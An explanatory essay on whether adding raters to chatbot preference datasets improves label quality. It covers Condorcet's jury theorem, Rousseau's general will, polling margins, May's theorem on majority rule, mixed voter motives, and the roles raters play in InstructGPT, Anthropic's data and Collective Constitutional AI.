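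Even without exact repeats, a developer needs a record of which judgements came from the same person. The record can use a code instead of a name, though a long list of someone's opinions may still identify them. Public datasets often lack this information. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that about 115 people produced the Anthropic data, but the released version has no information about who made each judgement. Outsiders therefore can't use it to check whether a dissenting vote came from a consistent minority or was an occasional slip. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets were collected with information about their raters.

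The developer also has to control which raters judge which items. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes three people labelling the emotions in 1,677 passages. One of them gave a main emotion for only 184, and the other two agreed more than usual on those passages. Comparing only the passages that all three had labelled would therefore have made the labels look more consistent than they were. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random which pairs to repeat and recording skipped pairs separately from answers of "no preference".

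## Could raters with different values still be tracking one truth?

Repeated judgements can show that 30% of raters consistently want encouragement about their business plans, but not whether they are wrong to want it. If one kind of answer is better for everybody, a rater can be sincere and consistent but still mistaken, and the jury theorem applies. The theorem's arithmetic might also apply to the separate question of how many people in a population prefer each answer. Or a developer might defend the majority's choice as fair, without claiming that it is correct.

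### If value questions have right answers

Political philosophers have debated whether votes can track a moral truth, largely by discussing the work of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a contemporary of Condorcet. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau held that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it agrees with the general will, roughly their common good, and that those who lose the vote learn they were mistaken about it. In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) identify three ideas that Rousseau shares with Condorcet: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when they honestly try to identify it, the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it.

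On this view, raters who choose the encouraging answer are like jurors who reach the wrong verdict. In his dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, the philosopher David Estlund argued similarly that democratic theory should treat votes as statements about the common interest rather than expressions of preference.

The right answer can depend on a standard that a society constructed rather than on a timeless moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a standard is enough if it existed before the vote and didn't depend on who voted. For example, a profession might have a settled rule that advisers must warn clients about serious risks, and raters could be right or wrong about whether an answer follows it.

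Wyckoff (2011), in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, objects that Rousseau's theory fails this condition. In Wyckoff's reading, the majority's opinion determines the general will and isn't merely evidence of it. A developer who defines the better response as whatever most raters choose has the same problem. By that definition, a pool of any size, even a single rater, is always right, so adding raters can't improve accuracy.

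Even if there is an independent right answer, a larger pool helps only if raters find it more than half the time. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, debated whether voters do. Waldron stresses that the theorem "faces two ways", since a large group whose members are usually wrong is almost certain to be wrong. Condorcet thought that only prejudice could make people do worse than chance, and that very large assemblies would contain a lot of it.

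Developers can test raters' competence on factual questions against an answer key, but nobody has a key for the question about the ageing parent and the care home. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute because a shared prejudice also produces agreement. A developer could test raters against judgments that almost everyone accepts on reflection, such as that a chatbot shouldn't mock a bereaved person. But raters who get these easy cases right may still do badly on disputed ones, because competence depends on the type of question.

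Better evidence would be that raters with different starting points move towards the same answer when they have more time, facts and arguments. But this evidence would be imperfect, because Waldron concedes that discussion can strengthen prejudices as well as correct them. If a 60–40 split survived the discussion, we would still need another reason to think the 60% were right.

More votes can't give us that reason. Suppose that 62% of a very large pool choose the blunt answer. If the blunt answer is right, the raters' average competence is 0.62, and if the encouraging one is right, it is 0.38. The votes fit both possibilities equally well. Suppose also that, before the vote, we thought the two answers equally likely to be right and were 80% confident that raters do better than chance on such questions. By Bayes' rule, we should now be 80% confident in the blunt answer. Another 100,000 raters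 who split the same way wouldn't change that, because we can be only as confident in the majority's answer as we are that raters do better than chance.

### Does a shared upbringing make raters err together?

Waldron argues that citizens who read the same newspapers and argue in the same coffee shops can still vote independently. He thinks a vote loses its independence when one person votes a certain way just because another did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, because common influences can lead people to make the same mistakes even if nobody copies anyone else.

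An example shows how far each is right. Raters from one culture learn as children that a parent's wishes come first, and 80% of them choose the parent-first answer about the care home. Given that upbringing, each rater decides alone, as Waldron requires. But each rater's competence is 0.8 if the tradition is right about this question and 0.2 if it is wrong. A large pool will almost certainly choose the tradition's answer either way, so its verdict is about as reliable as the tradition.

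Recruiting raters from other traditions would help more than recruiting more raters from the same one. If 11 traditions were each independently right with probability 0.6, and each had one vote, their majority would be right 75% of the time, whether each vote came from 1,000 raters or 10,000. Real traditions borrow from one another, so 11 of them would probably count for fewer than 11 independent votes.

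Condorcet's remedy was to limit what large assemblies decide. He thought an unenlightened people should vote directly only on matters such as security, liberty and property, which everyone knows enough to judge because their own interests are at stake. By the same reasoning, raters are more likely to judge competently whether an explanation was clear to them than what adult children owe their parents. Estlund came to doubt the theorem more generally. According to the encyclopedia, he rejects the competence assumption in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority* and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for an argument about democracy.

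Grofman and Feld, who defend the theorem, also limit its scope. In their reply in the 1989 exchange, they say that the search for a general will presupposes some shared basic values, and they deny that every choice has an answer in the public interest. They also say that when people judge two options by a common standard, we should expect a larger majority for the better one the more the options differ in value.

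The care home example breaks this pattern. There, 60% of raters prefer the parent-first answer to the balanced one, and all raters prefer the balanced answer to the own-life-first one. If these majorities were right and everyone used the same scale, the parent-first and own-life-first answers would be furthest apart, and all raters should prefer the parent-first one. Only 60% do. Either the raters don't share a scale, or most of them have misjudged a pair. But a pool that fits the pattern may still be divided. If 70% ranked the three answers in one order and 30% in the reverse order, every pair would split 70–30, which fits the pattern.

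### The pool as a poll

A developer can avoid the question of who is right by asking what share of a population prefers each answer. That share is a fact even if people want opposite things. If we draw $n$ raters at random and a share $s$ of the population prefers the blunt answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A larger sample reduces this margin but does not correct a biased method of recruitment. For a population in which 62% would choose the blunt answer, the table compares random recruitment with recruitment from a platform whose users choose it 68% of the time.

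| Raters | Margin for a random sample | Chance that a random sample's margin covers the true 62% | Same chance for the platform's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.5 points | 95% | 75% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 95% | 2% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 95% | almost zero |

With 100 raters from the platform, the margin of error is usually wide enough to include the true figure. With 10,000, the developer gets a precise figure that is wrong by about six points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of only 65 people.

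For a poll, the number of people matters more than the number of judgements. The 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT would give a margin of error of about ±15 points even if OpenAI had drawn them at random, and the 20 or so crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's data would give about ±21. Poll results also include raters' mistakes, so in the divided pool 38% choose encouragement although only 30% want it.

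The result also depends on which population the developer samples. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013) describes a 2006 referendum in which about 53% of voters in the city of Stockholm supported a congestion charge. Fourteen surrounding municipalities, whose residents often drove into the city, held their own referendums, and about 60% voted against it. Counting all the votes together would have produced a 52.5% majority against the charge. Many thousands of people voted, so the result depended on whose votes were counted rather than on sampling error. A chatbot developer likewise has to decide whether to poll current users, everyone who might use the chatbot, or everyone its answers might affect.

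A developer can ask raters what most people would prefer, rather than what they prefer themselves. That question has one right answer, and good judges of public opinion might do better than a random sample. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the average of many estimates converges on the truth only if the estimates are unbiased. If people are embarrassed to admit wanting encouragement, raters might guess on average that 85% of the public want bluntness when the true figure is 70%. With more raters, the average would then converge on 85%.

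Replacing a reliable percentage with a majority label hides the size of the minority, so it is better for the developer to keep the percentage. But the percentage doesn't determine what the chatbot should do. A developer who knows that 62% of people choose bluntness could make blunt answers the default, offer both kinds of answer, or ask each user.

### Majority rule as a fair procedure

People can accept a majority decision without believing that the majority is right. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant may take a vote because it gives each of them an equal say. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May showed that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions:

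- **Anonymity:** exchanging two people's votes doesn't change the result.
- **Neutrality:** exchanging the names of the options exchanges the result in the same way.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or winning and someone changes their vote in its favour, that option wins.

The proof starts with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If 50 people vote for each answer, swapping the answers' names leaves the counts unchanged, so the result must be a tie by neutrality. If one person then switches to the blunt answer, it must win by positive responsiveness, and more votes for it can't reverse that. The same reasoning applies to the encouraging answer, so the answer with more votes always wins.

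Common alternatives fail at least one condition. Giving reliable raters more weight violates anonymity. Declaring a tie unless one answer gets two thirds of the votes violates positive responsiveness, because one more vote may not break the tie.

May's theorem holds for three voters as well as for three million, so it gives no reason to enlarge a pool. The fairness it establishes is also only among the people who vote. If a developer hires 10,000 raters from one country to choose answers for users in another, majority rule treats the raters equally but gives the users no say.

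The conditions also don't account for how much people care. Berndt Rasmussen illustrates this with a pub whose customers vote on what to show on its only screen, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. The customers form three groups of equal size, and each group cares intensely about a different issue. On that issue, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite and outvote it. Each group wins the two votes it cares little about, but nobody comes to the pub because every group lost the vote it cared about most.

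Berndt Rasmussen defends a rule that gives people votes in proportion to what they have at stake, which would let each group win on its main issue. The rule gives up anonymity on each vote, and the pub would need to know how much each customer cared. A developer would need the same information about raters, which anonymous comparisons don't provide.

Another argument for majority rule, which Coyne mentions, is that people have more reason to accept a defeat if they have chances to win on many other issues. But a cultural minority may lose on nearly all of them. Such a group might prefer a lottery that picks one rater at random and follows that rater's choice. A lottery also treats everyone equally, and a group that makes up 30% of the pool would decide 30% of the time. May's theorem doesn't rule out the lottery, because it covers only rules that always give the same result for the same votes.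 Adding raters can't settle whether a majority or a lottery is fairer, because that is a moral question.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Each of these uses requires running the pool differently. The table shows what follows from each of Coyne's three roles for raters, with separate rows for evidence about facts and evidence about people's preferences.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine judgements |
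|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Keep the percentage |
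| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Depends on what is fair |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater's sincere disagreement with the designers therefore counted as an error.

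Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 work, in which crowdworkers largely followed their own intuitions, as evidence. The researchers selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement, and removed only a few people for very poor work. Coyne's classification seems right, but it leaves open whether the workers were providing evidence about what is helpful or about what people prefer. A small group of thoughtful workers might be a good choice for learning what is helpful, but it would be a poor sample for learning what people prefer.

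Neither project gave its raters only one role. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive, which treats applicants as a source of knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' judgement with the workers'. Coyne considers these minor inconsistencies. A more serious one occurs when designers want to reflect the public's preferences but remove dissenters or average out their votes as noise. That might be reasonable if the designers only wanted raters to imitate the designers' own judgement.

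Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. Evidence about facts is needed to judge whether a dose of medicine is correct, and evidence about a community's standards to judge whether song lyrics are offensive. Designers may decide the chatbot's tone themselves because the product is theirs, though they may want evidence about what customers like. Coyne allows the extension or authority role, but not the evidence role, where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. The care home question seems to be of this kind, and if so, the jury theorem doesn't apply to it.

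Coyne holds that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. A larger pool improves representation by making small groups less likely to be left out. A group that makes up 1% of the population would be absent from 37% of random samples of 100 people, but from almost no samples of 1,000. Its members would still have only about 1% of the votes in the larger pool.

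Raters have authority only if the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Otherwise, their ratings are a poll it can ignore. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that ranks public participation in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. It also points out that most people with a stake in how developers label data are not raters. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its raters as experts or representatives while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is still its own.

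Collective Constitutional AI, which let members of the public choose a chatbot's principles, comes closer to giving them authority. Coyne describes it as a mixture of authority and evidence. An AI model applies the chosen principles to possible outputs, which extends the public group's judgement instead of the designers'. The project deals with disagreement about the principles before training begins, because each principle is either on the list or not. Unless the developers keep the vote counts, a principle with 55% support looks the same as one with 95%.

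### When raters answer different questions

All these approaches assume that raters know which question they are answering. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne notes that a contractor could take this to mean applying the company's policy, the community's standards or their own opinion, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree.

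Rousseau complained that people who sell their votes answer the wrong question, saying what benefits a particular person or party when the assembly has asked what benefits the state. Estlund concludes that Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to voters who answer different questions, because they have no common judgement to pool.

Wolff (1994), in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem*, gives an example of what can go wrong. As Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises it, option A is in the interests of 40% of voters and option B in the interests of the other 60%. Twenty per cent of each group believe that A is best for everyone, and 80% believe that B is. The 40% vote for their own interests, while the 60% vote for what they believe is the common good. A then gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second group's:

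$$0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.52.$$

A wins with 52%, although it serves only 40% of voters and only 20% think it best for all.

The same could happen with raters. Suppose A is a technical answer about a mortgage and B is a plain one. The 40% of raters who like technical answers choose what they would want for themselves. The other 60% prefer plain answers but try to choose what is best for most users, and a fifth of them choose the technical one. The table shows which answer would win a majority vote if raters answered different questions, and which would win if they all answered the same one.

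| Raters | Technical answer wins, with mixed questions | Plain answer wins, if all choose for themselves | Plain answer wins, if all choose for most users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| 101 | 66% | 98% | above 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 90% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

A larger pool makes the plain answer more certain to win when all raters answer the same question, whichever it is, but makes the technical answer more certain to win when some raters answer one question and some the other. If the instructions said whose benefit to consider, 101 raters would do better than any number of raters with unclear instructions.

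Berndt Rasmussen objects that Wolff's result comes from some voters' mistakes about the common good, not from mixed motives. If the 60% had all judged the common good correctly, B would have won with 60% of the vote. She also gets the same 52% without mixed motives, by supposing that everyone votes for their own interests but a fifth of the 60% are mistaken about what those interests are.

She is right that Wolff's result requires mistakes, but mixed motives still matter. In her example, only the larger group makes mistakes. If a fifth of each group mistook their own interests, A would get $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ of the votes and lose. A would also lose, by 80 to 20, if everybody voted for the common good with the mistaken beliefs in Wolff's example. A wins only because the mistakes come mainly from one group, which happens in Wolff's example because the 40% don't vote on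 their beliefs about the common good.

Real voters seem to have mixed motives. According to the Election Law Blog, Matsusaka and Kendall estimate from California ballot measures between 1986 and 2020 that 46% to 87% of voters give significant weight to the common good. In the experiments in *Selfish and Cooperative Voting*, members of a majority group chose, for real payoffs, between a policy that was better for themselves and one that was better for society, and self-interest clearly affected their choices. Raters usually have less to gain from their votes, but they can still choose the answer they would like to receive, even when the developer wants to know what would help someone else.
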